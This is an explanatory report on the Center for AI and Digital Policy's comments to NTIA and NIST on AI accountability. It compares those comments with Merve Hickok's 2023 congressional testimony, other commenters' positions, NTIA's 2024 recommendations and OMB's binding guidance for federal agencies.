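# Merve Hickok and CAIDP's comments to NTIA and NIST on AI accountability

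## Who filed the comments, and what the agencies could do with them

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is an independent non-profit in Washington, D.C., that reviews national AI policies, trains people to work on them and presses governments for binding laws. In June 2023 it sent comments on AI accountability to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and in February 2024 it answered a request for information from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both agencies are part of the US Department of Commerce. AI accountability means arrangements that make the developers and deployers of AI show that their systems can be trusted, and face consequences when they cannot. CAIDP wanted the law to require this, but neither agency could impose such duties on AI companies. They could only recommend them or write guidance that companies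 could choose to follow.

### CAIDP and Merve Hickok

Marc Rotenberg founded CAIDP in 2020, after a long career at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group he led from 1994. CAIDP's stated goals include new legal frameworks for AI, such as the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Its main publication, *AI and Democratic Values*, grades countries on their AI policies and covered 75 of them by early 2023. In the chapter on the United States, CAIDP found no unified national policy and no legal framework for AI safeguards.

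Merve Hickok came to the organization from banking. At Bank of America Merrill Lynch, she was responsible for recruitment technology internationally. She says she left because hiring tools could reject candidates for reasons unrelated to the job. She then found similar barriers in lending, tenant screening and health services.

It is unclear which title Hickok held at CAIDP when it wrote to NTIA in June 2023. On March 3, 2023, CAIDP (2023) wrote to the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the President. Rotenberg signed as president, Hickok as research director and Wonki Min for the board. Five days later Hickok testified to Congress as "Chairwoman and Research Director", while the House Oversight Committee's hearing page listed her as "Senior Research Director". By July 10, 2023, CAIDP was calling Rotenberg its executive director. CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group* (2026)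 lists Hickok as president and policy director. She therefore became president sometime after March 2023, most likely around the middle of that year, given Rotenberg's change of title.

CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment*, the web page that summarizes the organization's June 2023 comments, presents them as CAIDP's own and names no individual author. NIST also listed the response of February 2, 2024, under the organization's name alone. The arguments in both filings are therefore CAIDP's, and Hickok's personal position has to be established from what she signed or said, above all in her appearance before Congress.

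### The testimony of March 2023

That appearance was on March 8, 2023, before the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. (CAIDP misdates it to 2022 in its list of statements.) The question in the hearing's title was whether the country was ready for a "tech revolution". Hickok (2023), in *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, answered no: "We do not have the guardrails in place, the laws that we need". She added that the public lacked education about AI and the government lacked expertise.

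Her case rested mostly on systems already in use, including hiring algorithms that disadvantage people with disabilities, health algorithms that make poor predictions for Black and brown patients, and facial recognition that had led to the arrest of innocent people. She described all of them as opaque, with neither the person affected nor the company running the system able to say what a decision was based on. If she is right, good intentions are not enough, because a company cannot check its own results.

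Hickok asked Congress to pass legislation that would promote algorithmic transparency, limit bias and hold technology companies accountable. She also wanted Congress to hear from people whom AI systems had harmed. As a starting point, she endorsed Representative Ted Lieu's proposal for an agency to assess these issues. She did not specify who would test a system, what criteria they would use, or what would happen if it failed.

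Hickok told the members that the United States had led the work on international AI principles but had been slow to protect fundamental rights, "focusing instead on technical standards". This complaint bears directly on what CAIDP later sent to NIST. The government also spent heavily on research and procurement without demanding algorithmic accountability from the firms that received the money.

The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), shows that the other witnesses had different priorities. Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive, wanted American firms and universities to build the technology, with Congress working "on the edges where you have misuse". Aleksander Mądry of MIT called regulation an important tool but warned against rushing it, and thought the government should begin by questioning the companies. Scott Crowder of IBM recommended that companies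 appoint a lead AI ethics official and an ethics board. The subcommittee's chair, the Republican Nancy Mace, called in her opening statement for a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable, then revealed that ChatGPT had written the statement. By the end she said in her own words that she did not think the country was ready. CAIDP later quoted this remark as agreement with Hickok, though it did not endorse a statute.

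### What NTIA and NIST can and cannot do

NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. Most of its programs concern broadband access and the use of radio spectrum. It can study AI, publish a report and recommend that Congress or other agencies act, but it cannot license an AI model, fine a developer or order a product off the market. Business groups noticed that NTIA's questions were broad for an agency with this role. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) thanked NTIA for asking them as the President's "principal advisor" on these issues, then raised concerns about the "enormous scope" of the request. The Chamber preferred a voluntary, risk-based framework, close to the opposite of what CAIDP wanted.

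NIST develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary; a joint US-EU roadmap describes it as "not a compliance mechanism". A NIST document can gain legal force if a statute, regulation or contract refers to it, but that force comes from whoever made the reference.

In the same months, CAIDP also turned to an enforcement agency. On March 30, 2023, it filed a 46-page complaint asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to investigate OpenAI and to stop further commercial releases of its GPT models until safeguards were in place. The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive practices by individual companies. In a March 2022 settlement, for example, it made a company that had improperly collected children's data destroy both the data and any algorithms derived from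 it. According to CAIDP's *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal Trade Commission 2023)* (2023), newspapers reported in July 2023 that the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI. CAIDP treats this as the investigation it had requested. The subjects overlap closely, but that does not prove the complaint led to the investigation. A comment to NTIA or NIST could not have led to one, because neither agency can open that kind of proceeding.

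### A request for comment is not a rulemaking

Federal agencies that do have regulatory power normally follow the rulemaking procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, cites its legal authority, and takes public comments. If it goes ahead, it issues a final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and that rule binds the people it covers. The agency must also respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). A commenter harmed by the final rule can challenge it in court, and the court may set the rule aside if the agency did not properly address a serious objection.

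A request for comment involves much less. In April 2023 NTIA (2023) published 34 questions, set a deadline of June 12 and said it would rely on the comments, along with other public engagement, to write a report on AI accountability policy. There was no draft rule to object to, and no final rule would follow. Requests for information work the same way. In its *Request for Information* (2024) on government purchases of AI, the White House budget office (OMB) promised only that comments "may be used to inform sound decision-making".

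CAIDP understood the distinction, since it was pressing the same budget office for actual regulations. Its March 2023 letter argued that a 2020 executive order and the AI in Government Act of the same year required the office to seek public comment on rules for federal agencies' use of AI. CAIDP called this work "very delayed" and renewed its demand on April 24, seven weeks before it filed with NTIA.

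On its NTIA page, CAIDP told other would-be commenters that an agency might disagree with them, but that they were "entitled to a 'reasoned response'" to their recommendations. That is legally true of a rulemaking, but the Administrative Procedure Act creates no such entitlement when the outcome is a report. NTIA said it would rely on the comments but did not promise to answer each one. CAIDP repeated the advice word for word in its *OSTP RFI*, about a White House strategy, and its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), neither of which concerned a rulemaking. The phrase is best read as a standard of good administration that CAIDP thinks agencies ought to meet.

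NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, and an employee read every one, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves. Of the 175 or so from institutions, industry supplied 48% and non-profit advocacy groups 37%, which makes CAIDP one of roughly 65 organizations of its type. NIST's list of comments on its own request has about 240 entries, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and a joint submission from 20 states. CAIDP could hope to persuade either agency, but it had little legal recourse if it failed.

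### The four texts CAIDP builds on

CAIDP's demands draw on four existing documents. The one most closely tied to CAIDP is the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil-society declaration. Rotenberg, CAIDP's founder, helped to draft it, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)*, so CAIDP is partly applying its founder's own standards when it measures an agency against the Guidelines. Their 12 points include a person's right to have a human make decisions about them and a duty to avoid unfair bias. The key point for accountability is the obligation of assessment, which allows an institution to deploy an AI system "only after an adequate evaluation" of its purpose, benefits and risks, and makes the institution responsible for the system's decisions.

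The United States helped lead the work on the 2019 AI Principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. More than 50 countries had endorsed the principles by the time of Hickok's testimony, and they became the basis for the G20's AI guidelines. Under their accountability principle, "AI actors" should answer for the proper functioning of their systems according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. Those qualifiers give companies a lot of discretion. CAIDP mainly argues that the United States should carry out the principles because it has already endorsed them.

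That argument is weaker for UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Hickok told Congress that almost two hundred countries had endorsed it, but the United States did not rejoin UNESCO until July 2023, a month after CAIDP cited the Recommendation to NTIA.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is American. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published it in October 2022, with five principles:

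- safe and effective systems
- protection from algorithmic discrimination
- data privacy
- notice and explanation
- human alternatives, with a person to fall back on when a system fails

CAIDP had called the Blueprint possibly the most significant AI policy initiative in the country. Under the heading of notice, the Blueprint calls for people to learn who designed each component of a system and who is using it. Without that information, someone refused a loan or a job may not know whom to challenge.

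None of the four is enforceable against a company, so Rotenberg and Hickok urged "legislative implementation" of the Blueprint in their March 2023 letter. CAIDP followed the same reasoning in its comments to NTIA three months later: the principles exist and governments have endorsed several of them, but a law with remedies is missing.

### Executive Order 14110

The federal government's position changed between CAIDP's two filings. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the development and use of AI. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes the order as covering safety and security, privacy, algorithmic discrimination, effects on workers and the government's own use of AI. In a letter dated November 14, CAIDP quoted the order's commitment to enforce existing consumer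 protection law as a reason for the FTC to proceed with the OpenAI case.

The order also gave NIST a set of assignments, and in February 2024 CAIDP answered NIST's request for help with some of them. NIST limited the scope of the request because it was separately handling its tasks on cybersecurity and privacy, synthetic DNA, and the minimum risk practices that federal agencies were to follow. It also encouraged respondents to review its existing guidance, including the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST, a standards body, had asked how it should carry out a president's instructions, and CAIDP responded by asking it for binding duties.

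Those instructions lasted less than fifteen months. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without a vote in Congress, and Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that rescinded many of Biden's. Some accounts give a later date. *White House Seeks Public Comment on U.S. AI Strategy*, from the advertising trade association 4As, attributes the revocation to an order of January 23, but that separate order referred to Biden's as already revoked. It called for a new AI Action Plan within 180 days and a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order.

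## What CAIDP asked NTIA to require

NTIA published its request in the Federal Register on April 13, 2023. The agency wanted advice on "AI assurance", meaning evidence that lets outsiders judge whether a system is legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. It compared assurance to financial audits, which give investors a reason to believe a company's accounts, and to safety checks on food and cars. These comparisons suit CAIDP's case because public companies and carmakers have to meet legally backed standards, which AI developers mostly did not have to do at the time.

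The 34 questions in NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) cover the purpose of audits, what records companies should keep, where in the supply chain duties should fall, and the cost. NTIA also asked how "supposed accountability measures might mask or minimize AI risks", and whether measures should be voluntary or mandatory depending on the risk.

CAIDP filed its comments on the last day, June 12, and condensed them into six points on its website:

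1. Companies should not release unsafe AI products.
2. Accountability practices must protect fundamental rights, democratic values and the rule of law.
3. They must include the best practices in the Universal Guidelines for AI, the OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation.
4. Impact assessments, audits and certifications should be mandatory throughout a system's life.
5. The law should set standards for AI accountability, with enforceable remedies.
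6. The United States should support a comprehensive AI treaty that covers government and business alike.

The full filing, in docket NTIA-2023-0005, may go into more detail, so CAIDP may have addressed matters that these six points omit.

### Safety, rights and existing principles

CAIDP pointed out that President Biden had said at least twice that companies should keep unsafe products off the market, and NTIA's own announcement of the request made the same point. But this demand changes nothing if a company decides for itself whether its product is safe. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) put the burden on designers and deployers to demonstrate safety and effectiveness before they could expect the public's trust. CAIDP's wording fits that approach, but its six points don't specify which authority would check the evidence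 or block a release, or how safe a product must be. For example, a diagnostic system that misses one tumor in a hundred might be safer than the doctors it assists but would still fail a test that allowed no harm.

The demand about rights widens what an assessor has to examine. Facial recognition software can identify people accurately and still let the police track everyone who attends a protest, so an accuracy test alone would miss the main objection to it. CAIDP did not offer a way for an auditor to measure damage to democratic values. NTIA warned that agreed standards might not be achievable for some aspects of trustworthiness, and that in some contexts the only way to meet a goal would be not to deploy AI.

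The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which CAIDP's founder had once led, made a narrower request. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), Ben Winters and Kabbas Azhar asked NTIA to focus on disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for a protected group whether or not anyone intended them. They thought the word "bias" could suggest intent, and they tied their test to civil rights statutes already in force, which an auditor could use as a starting point.

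CAIDP's use of existing international principles saves governments from negotiating new ones, but not all of those principles support binding requirements. In a passage that NTIA quoted, the UNESCO Recommendation encourages governments to consider certification as a form of "soft governance", but CAIDP wanted certification to be mandatory. The UNESCO text can therefore supply criteria for a certificate but gives little support for requiring one. CAIDP was more direct in its advice to other commenters before the deadline, which recommended federal legislation based on the Universal Guidelines.

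### How the tools work, and what they miss

CAIDP's fourth and most practical demand was that assessments, audits and certifications provide transparency, auditability (an outsider can test the system), traceability (someone can follow a decision back to the data and design choices behind it) and contestability (the person affected can challenge the result). NTIA found that policy documents use "assessment" and "audit" inconsistently, so the table gives the usual meanings.

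| Tool | Who acts | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Usually the developer or deployer | Ideally before use, with later updates | Purpose, data, alternatives, affected groups, likely harms |
| Audit | An internal team or an outside party | At a set moment, or repeatedly | Tests and records, compared with a benchmark or legal rule |
| Certification | A certifying body, or sometimes the developer | Usually after testing and before sale | Proof that a system or auditor meets a set standard |
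| Transparency | Developers and deployers | From development onward | Documentation, logs, notices to the people affected |

An impact assessment can miss harms its writers fail to imagine, and those writers often work for the company that wants to launch the product. Supply chains make harms even harder to foresee. NTIA explained that a developer may train a tool on a customer's data without knowing how the customer collected it, and the customer may then use the tool in ways the developer never intended. A developer's assessment before sale and an employer's assessment before use would examine different things, so a law that required only one would leave some risks unexamined.

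The mandatory assessments CAIDP asked for would not necessarily be made public or include third-party testing. EPIC compared five enacted, proposed or optional assessment schemes, including Colorado's privacy law, a Washington State bill and the Canadian government's tool for its own systems. All five cover a system's purpose, its costs and benefits, and its disparate impact. Only the Washington bill and the Canadian tool provide for full public disclosure of the assessment, and Colorado's law does not call for third-party testing.

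Audits differ mainly in how much access the auditor has. In a "black box" audit, outsiders feed inputs to a system and study the outputs without the company's help. In a "white box" audit, the company gives auditors access to the model and its processes. It is harder for a company to influence a black-box audit, but the auditors may not find out why a system fails. White-box auditors can find this out, but they depend on the company's cooperation.

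Either kind can be too narrow. US regulators use the four-fifths rule as a rough check for discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, a tool that passes 50 of every 100 men should pass at least 40 of every 100 women. NTIA cited an audit that tested a candidate-screening tool against this rule. The check is useful, but a tool that chose applicants at random would generally pass it. Another study NTIA cited concluded that automated personality tests used in hiring lacked validity. An auditor who looked only at selection rates could approve such a test. NTIA said that narrow audits may create a "false sense" of assurance. Even a broad audit describes the system only as it was on the day of the test, before any later changes to the model or its data.

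Certification also risks misleading buyers, who see the certificate but not the test. EPIC warned that consumers might take a quality certificate to mean that a system was free of risk, even though AI systems change often and produce outputs that nobody anticipated. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was more open to certificates for higher-risk uses, but it had in mind a weaker kind, in which developers explain the standards they hold themselves to. A company with low standards could honestly issue such a certificate. In its summary, CAIDP asks for certification without ruling out this weaker kind.

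Transparency makes AI actors accountable only if regulators, courts or customers act on what they learn. As Goodman (2024) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, NTIA's eventual response to the comments, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable". Contestability has the same limit. A rejected tenant who knows exactly why the software turned her down still needs someone with the power to reverse the decision.

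### What CAIDP specified and what it left open

CAIDP said that the three tools should be compulsory and apply throughout a system's life, and that the law should provide remedies. Its six points leave most of the design to Congress or an agency. They do not specify whether auditors must be independent, who would pay them, how often they would repeat their audits or who would punish a failure. "Throughout the AI lifecycle" could mean continuous monitoring or one check at each stage, from the first decision to use AI to deployment.

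EPIC answered several of these questions. It wanted yearly audits for accuracy, bias and disparate impact, investigations by independent third parties, and public money for auditors and for smaller firms that needed help. The duty would fall on whoever was ultimately responsible for deployment. An employer would therefore be accountable for a biased hiring tool it had bought, which would give it a reason to write audit terms into its contract with the vendor. EPIC also argued for regulating vendors, since a vendor's fix reaches all its clients.

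Who pays matters because audits and assessments can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the Chamber, which said vendors would pass the expense on to their customers. Start-ups might merge with larger companies or never enter the market. The Chamber had an interest in stressing the burden and gave no breakdown of the figure, but the worry is reasonable if the same audit applies to every system regardless of size. The public funding EPIC proposed would reduce the problem for small firms, but taxpayers would bear the cost.

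The most important omission is probably which AI systems the requirements would cover. NTIA's definition of AI includes systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, which covers a lot of ordinary software. A mandatory certificate for a music recommender would be hard to justify. EPIC was willing to make accountability measures mandatory regardless of how sensitive the context was, while the Chamber wanted regulators to concentrate on the most harmful uses. CAIDP did not choose between these approaches in its six points.

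### The case for legal standards and remedies

NTIA asked whether accountability practices could have "meaningful impact in the absence of legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds". CAIDP answered no in nearly the same words, but replaced "risk thresholds" with "remedies", which shifts the focus from how much risk is too much to what happens after a breach.

CAIDP's summary states the conclusion without the steps that lead to it. The argument seems to need these:

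1. An assessment or audit produces findings, and someone still has to act on them.
2. Acting on a bad finding costs the company money, through delay, redesign or a cancelled product.
3. If the law sets no standard, the company can choose the test and decide what counts as a pass.
4. If the law provides no remedy, a company can ignore a bad finding and leave the people it harms to bear the loss.
5. Companies will therefore not act reliably on bad findings unless the law defines failure and attaches a consequence to it.

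This supports the claim that the practices would not work reliably. CAIDP made the stronger claim that they would have no meaningful impact, and there is evidence against it. In a 2019 study that NTIA cited, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini looked at companies that an outside audit had publicly named because their facial analysis products made many more errors on darker-skinned women. The companies then cut those errors substantially, although no law set an error rate. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would phase out emotion recognition in its facial recognition service because of a lack of evidence that the feature worked.

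The Chamber argued that legal and reputational risks already give companies strong reasons to avoid harm. Neil Chilson and Will Rinehart (2023) went further in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*. They said that society already has accountability mechanisms that will apply to AI, many of them market-based, and that NTIA should identify any sustained market failures before the government acts.

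Reputation works best as a check when the person harmed is a customer, or when a researcher makes the failure public. A job applicant doesn't buy the hiring software and probably won't know that it rejected her, while the employer who uses it may be satisfied. Hickok's examples before Congress, such as hiring tools and facial recognition that led to wrongful arrests, were mostly of this type. For such systems, the argument that the market will correct failures is weak, and it is easy to describe a sustained market failure of the kind Chilson and Rinehart wanted NTIA to look for.

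The Chamber's appeal to existing liability is a better argument, though it supports CAIDP's position as much as it weakens it. The Chamber cited a joint statement by the Justice Department, the FTC and two other agencies, and said that many existing laws already allow the necessary oversight of AI. This fairly corrects any suggestion that AI operated outside the law in 2023. An employer, for example, has a reason to check its hiring software because discrimination law lets rejected applicants sue. But that assessment has force because a legal standard and a remedy back it, which is CAIDP's point. The Chamber also praised banking, its most successful example, where strict compliance standards and regular examination by supervisors likewise give assessments force and catch problems before they reach consumers.

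The real disagreement is therefore about how much AI falls outside existing law, and who should have to find out. The Chamber wanted regulators to rely on current rules, fill gaps where they appear, and let each industry set its own pace of review. This would avoid duplication, since insurers, for example, already answer to state regulators who define unfair discrimination. The Chamber also wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law before any AI law. But regulators need information to find gaps, and the Chamber expected companies to treat many of their records, including data sources and changes to a model, as proprietary and to keep them for internal review. Regulators may well learn about a gap from people who have already been harmed.

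The Chamber's objection to compulsory outside audits is harder to dismiss. It said that the field still lacked research, standardization and enough practitioners, and NTIA listed similar barriers. If a law had required every company to buy an audit in 2023, companies would have had to use whichever auditors were available, and those auditors would have chosen their own benchmarks. CAIDP's argument implies that the standards should come first, but CAIDP does not say in what order its six points should be carried out.

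The two sides also disagreed about what a company should gain by testing itself. If governments passed laws on algorithmic bias, the Chamber wanted a defense for companies that had tested their own systems and taken active steps to fix any problems they found. This would encourage testing, perhaps quickly. EPIC was worried about a similar kind of protection in privacy law. Citing the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman, it argued that vague, process-based rules had let companies create paperwork that shields them from liability without protecting anyone. A defense for self-testing would meet much of this concern if it required companies to prove that their fixes worked, but not if it accepted any active step.

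Other advocates shared CAIDP's view that accountability procedures need legal backing. Garcia (2023) argued in *Comments of Public Knowledge* that accountability measures must be enforceable and under democratic control. Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023), in *Comments of the Cordell Institute on AI Accountability*, expected rules such as the ban on unfair and deceptive practices to strengthen audits and certifications. But a legal requirement does not guarantee a good audit. NTIA cited a critique of how FTC-ordered third-party privacy audits worked in practice. Consumer Reports told NTIA that regulators should not rely on accountability tools alone, and should also ban technologies that are too risky to deploy and give individuals due process rights. CAIDP's case is strongest as the more modest claim that legal standards and remedies are necessary but not sufficient to protect people who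 never chose the system used to judge them.

### A binding treaty

CAIDP's last demand would extend these duties beyond the United States. To that end, it asked other commenters to support the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which governments were still negotiating, and it has since campaigned for countries to sign and ratify it. A treaty binds the governments that join it, so a company's duties would still depend on each country's own laws. CAIDP's insistence on covering both the public and private sectors matters because a treaty limited to government systems would not reach the lenders, landlords and employers in many of Hickok's examples.

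The Chamber also wanted rules to be consistent across countries, because conflicting ones raise costs for global companies. It preferred industry-led standards and promoting NIST's voluntary framework internationally. Companies would then face similar tests in different countries but would have no new legal duty to take them.

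## What NTIA recommended, and which duties became binding

NTIA published its response on March 27, 2024, nine months after the comment deadline. On the main question, its position was closer to CAIDP's than to the Chamber's. Goodman wrote that federal policy should not "lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices" and that the government should require some accountability measures, depending on the risk. But NTIA could only recommend these measures. The binding duties that followed came from OMB and state legislatures, and most apply to federal agencies or the largest AI developers.

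### From disclosure to consequences

NTIA described accountability as a chain. AI companies first document their systems, publish some of the details and give outsiders access. Auditors and other evaluators use that information to test the systems. Courts, regulators and customers then act on the results.

Developers and the companies that use their tools have to share information with each other. An employer that buys a hiring tool may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. The developer needs to know how the tool performs after employers have adapted it.

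Goodman found that voluntary disclosure was uneven. Many developers publish "model cards", short documents on a model's uses, performance and limits. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke down the training data by source, including 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta said only that it used a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or training method. These gaps make it hard to compare models, or to tell whether a company is withholding information or doesn't have it. Meta's reduced disclosure also supports CAIDP's case for legal duties, because companies can stop disclosing information voluntarily.

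NTIA said much less about consequences. It treated the question of how AI liability should work as largely outside the report's scope, although CAIDP's demand for enforceable remedies depends on the answer.

### Eight recommendations against six demands

NTIA recommended that the federal government:

1. write guidelines for AI audits and auditors
2. improve standard disclosures about AI systems
3. work with stakeholders on recommendations about liability
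4. invest in the people, data and computing power that evaluators need
5. fund research on testing, access to systems and ways to trace AI-generated content
6. require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems "as needed"
7. build capacity to handle risks that cut across industries, for example with national registries of high-risk systems and AI incidents
8. require sound AI practices from federal contractors and grantees

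Only the recommendations on independent evaluation and on contractors would directly create duties for companies.

| CAIDP's demand | NTIA's nearest recommendation | How close |
|---|---|---|
| No release of unsafe products | Consider requiring proof of claims or certification before release for certain high-risk systems | Partial: no general ban |
| Protect rights, democratic values and the rule of law | Focus requirements on systems likely to harm rights or safety | Partial: no test for democratic values |
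| Use the Universal Guidelines, OECD principles and UNESCO Recommendation | Build on NIST's framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Weak: different texts, though some of the content overlaps |
| Mandatory assessments, audits and certifications throughout a system's life | Require independent evaluation of high-risk systems as needed, in some cases both before release and afterwards | Closest match, but for fewer systems |
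| Legal standards with enforceable remedies | Use existing or new agency powers, and study liability | Partial on standards, weak on remedies |
| A comprehensive AI treaty | Align inspections with friendly countries and support international technical standards | No match |

NTIA was more definite than CAIDP's six points about what counts as an audit. It used "audit" only for independent evaluations, so a company's review of its own product would not count. NTIA also said that developers and deployers should be responsible for proving that their systems perform as claimed and in a trustworthy way.

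### How much "as needed" takes back

NTIA recommended that agencies use "existing and/or new authorities" to require independent evaluations "as needed", and that high-risk systems face them "in some circumstances". These qualifiers leave agencies wide discretion. An agency could follow the recommendation by requiring annual audits of every medical AI system or by deciding that no system needs one yet.

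Some of this flexibility is defensible. NTIA thought audits were probably appropriate for any high-risk system, but it might not be feasible to require them all at once because the field lacked standards and qualified auditors, so it suggested delaying some requirements. It also expected requirements to speed up the field's development, presumably because more people will train as auditors if the law guarantees them work. This partly answers the Chamber's objection that there were too few auditors, since a legislature can pass the duty now and set a later start date.

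The body of the report is more concrete than its final recommendations, which ask only for guidelines and possible certification of auditors. Drawing on comments about financial auditing, Goodman listed the idea of an oversight board that would train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Public companies that develop or deploy AI could also be required to assess their own controls every year and have an auditor attest to the result.

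The wording on liability is weaker still. CAIDP had asked for enforceable remedies, but NTIA said only that agencies "should work with stakeholders to make recommendations" about applying existing rules and, where needed, adding to them. It proposed further study, including a meeting of legal experts and affected communities. It left open whether developers should pay for harm only when they are at fault, whether auditors should be liable for bad audits, and whether companies that follow good practices should get some protection from lawsuits.

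### Are audits worth the cost?

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected that audits divert resources. This is a fair concern, particularly for small companies, where the engineers who prepare records for an auditor may be the ones who would otherwise be fixing the product. The think tank also told NTIA that regulators should focus on the organizations that deploy algorithms, because their decisions most influence how algorithms affect society. On that view, much of the money spent auditing developers would be misdirected.

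Goodman acknowledged the cost of audits, which includes technical and legal expertise, test data and computing power. But the Certification Working Group, another commenter, argued that audits cost little compared with developing an AI system. That argument is stronger for a leading model than for a start-up's scheduling software.

NTIA wanted outside audits mainly because companies may judge themselves too leniently. The engineering association IEEE called it a "clear conflict of interest" for developers to certify their own software. Independent checks have also proved necessary in other fields, and a legal requirement would discourage false claims about what a product can do. To limit the expense, NTIA pointed to proposals for shared audit standards, for audits that build on a company's internal assessments, and for tools that let auditors ask specific questions without receiving all the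 underlying data.

The objection is therefore a good argument against auditing everything, but a much weaker one against auditing high-risk systems, where the harm to other people from an undetected fault can outweigh the cost of the audit to the company.

### A job applicant under both approaches

Suppose a private hospital buys a tool that scores job applications and uses it to decide which nurses to interview. The tool misreads an out-of-state license and gives a qualified nurse a low score. The hospital tells her only that it has chosen other candidates.

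Under CAIDP's demands, the law would require the tool to undergo an impact assessment, an audit, certification and further checks while the hospital used it. One of these might catch the problem with licenses. If none did, the records should still let someone trace the low score to the misread document. The nurse could challenge the result and would be legally entitled to a remedy, though CAIDP's six points don't specify whether that means an interview, compensation or something else.

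Before an audit of a hiring tool became compulsory under NTIA's recommendations, an agency would have to classify the tool as high-risk, which is likely, and have the power to require the audit. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, but cannot issue substantive regulations under it. Requiring audits of all hiring tools would therefore probably need a new law.

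If the rest of NTIA's program worked, the developer would tell the hospital about the tool's limits, and the hospital would tell applicants that it was using AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that people in the nurse's position may not know an AI system was involved. With that disclosure, the nurse might discover why she was rejected, but she would still need a legal claim. If the tool had marked down applicants of one race, she could rely on discrimination law, and the audit would help her prove her case. But discrimination law does not cover a mistake, such as misreading her license, that has nothing to do with a protected characteristic.

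The most important practical difference is that CAIDP wanted people to be able to challenge a wrong decision, while NTIA's proposals would mostly help them prove that a decision was unlawful.

### Did CAIDP influence the report?

NTIA's report cites CAIDP once, in a footnote to a passage on technical standards. Such standards can specify how to measure a risk without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Goodman concluded that separate legal or regulatory requirements must set norms and "compel adherence". The footnote cites NIST's framework first, then CAIDP's comment that the framework is voluntary and does not create adequate incentives for accountability. It also mentions CAIDP's idea of certification programs under federal AI legislation. Hickok's name does not appear, although another footnote lists the hearing at which she testified.

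NTIA noticed CAIDP's central argument and used it to support a conclusion CAIDP wanted. That is some evidence of influence, but not much, because NTIA cited the Center for Democracy & Technology and the accounting firm PwC in more than a dozen footnotes each. Citations are an imperfect measure, since an official can be persuaded by one comment and cite another that makes the point better.

Nor does the agreement in the table show that CAIDP caused it. Many others asked for similar things:

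- The AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, wanted mandatory audits.
- Anthropic wanted mandatory adversarial testing before release.
- BSA, a software industry group, supported mandatory impact assessments.
- OpenAI supported licensing for the most capable future models.

NTIA had asked about mandatory measures before CAIDP filed its comments. By the time NTIA published its report, it could draw on Executive Order 14110, a draft OMB memorandum and the nearly finished EU AI Act. NTIA would probably have reached similar conclusions without CAIDP's comments.

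The demands that few others made are a better test of CAIDP's influence. NTIA did not recommend an AI treaty or adopt the Universal Guidelines, the two requests most distinctive to CAIDP. If CAIDP had substantially shaped the report, it would probably reflect at least one of them.

The number of comments doesn't show whether CAIDP changed the outcome either. Industry supplied nearly half of the institutional comments to NTIA, yet the agency rejected the purely voluntary approach that many business groups preferred. About 47% of the individual commenters worried about AI companies' use of copyrighted work, but NTIA largely left that subject to other agencies. Showing that CAIDP made a difference would require evidence such as an earlier draft or an account from an official who worked on the report.

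### Federal agencies got binding rules first

CAIDP's campaign for rules on the government's own use of AI had a firmer legal basis than its comments to NTIA, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance to federal agencies within 270 days. That deadline passed in September 2021, and CAIDP was still asking for action in April 2023.

OMB issued the guidance on March 28, 2024, one day after NTIA's report. Agencies had until December 1 to adopt minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, get a waiver or extension, or stop using the AI. The practices included an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions, continued monitoring, and a review by someone in the agency who had not helped develop the system. For AI that affected rights, agencies also had to look for discrimination and, where practicable, let people appeal to a human. The guidance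 did not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

This comes close to CAIDP's demand for compulsory checks throughout a system's life. The memorandum would have presumed that the screening tool affected the nurse's rights if she had applied to a Veterans Affairs hospital, but it placed no direct duties on private employers.

OMB issued the guidance on March 28, the last of the 150 days Executive Order 14110 had allowed. That deadline explains the timing more simply than CAIDP's pressure does, though the pressure may have helped. CAIDP then filed comments on government purchases of AI on April 29, 2024, and OMB issued a separate memorandum on that subject in September.

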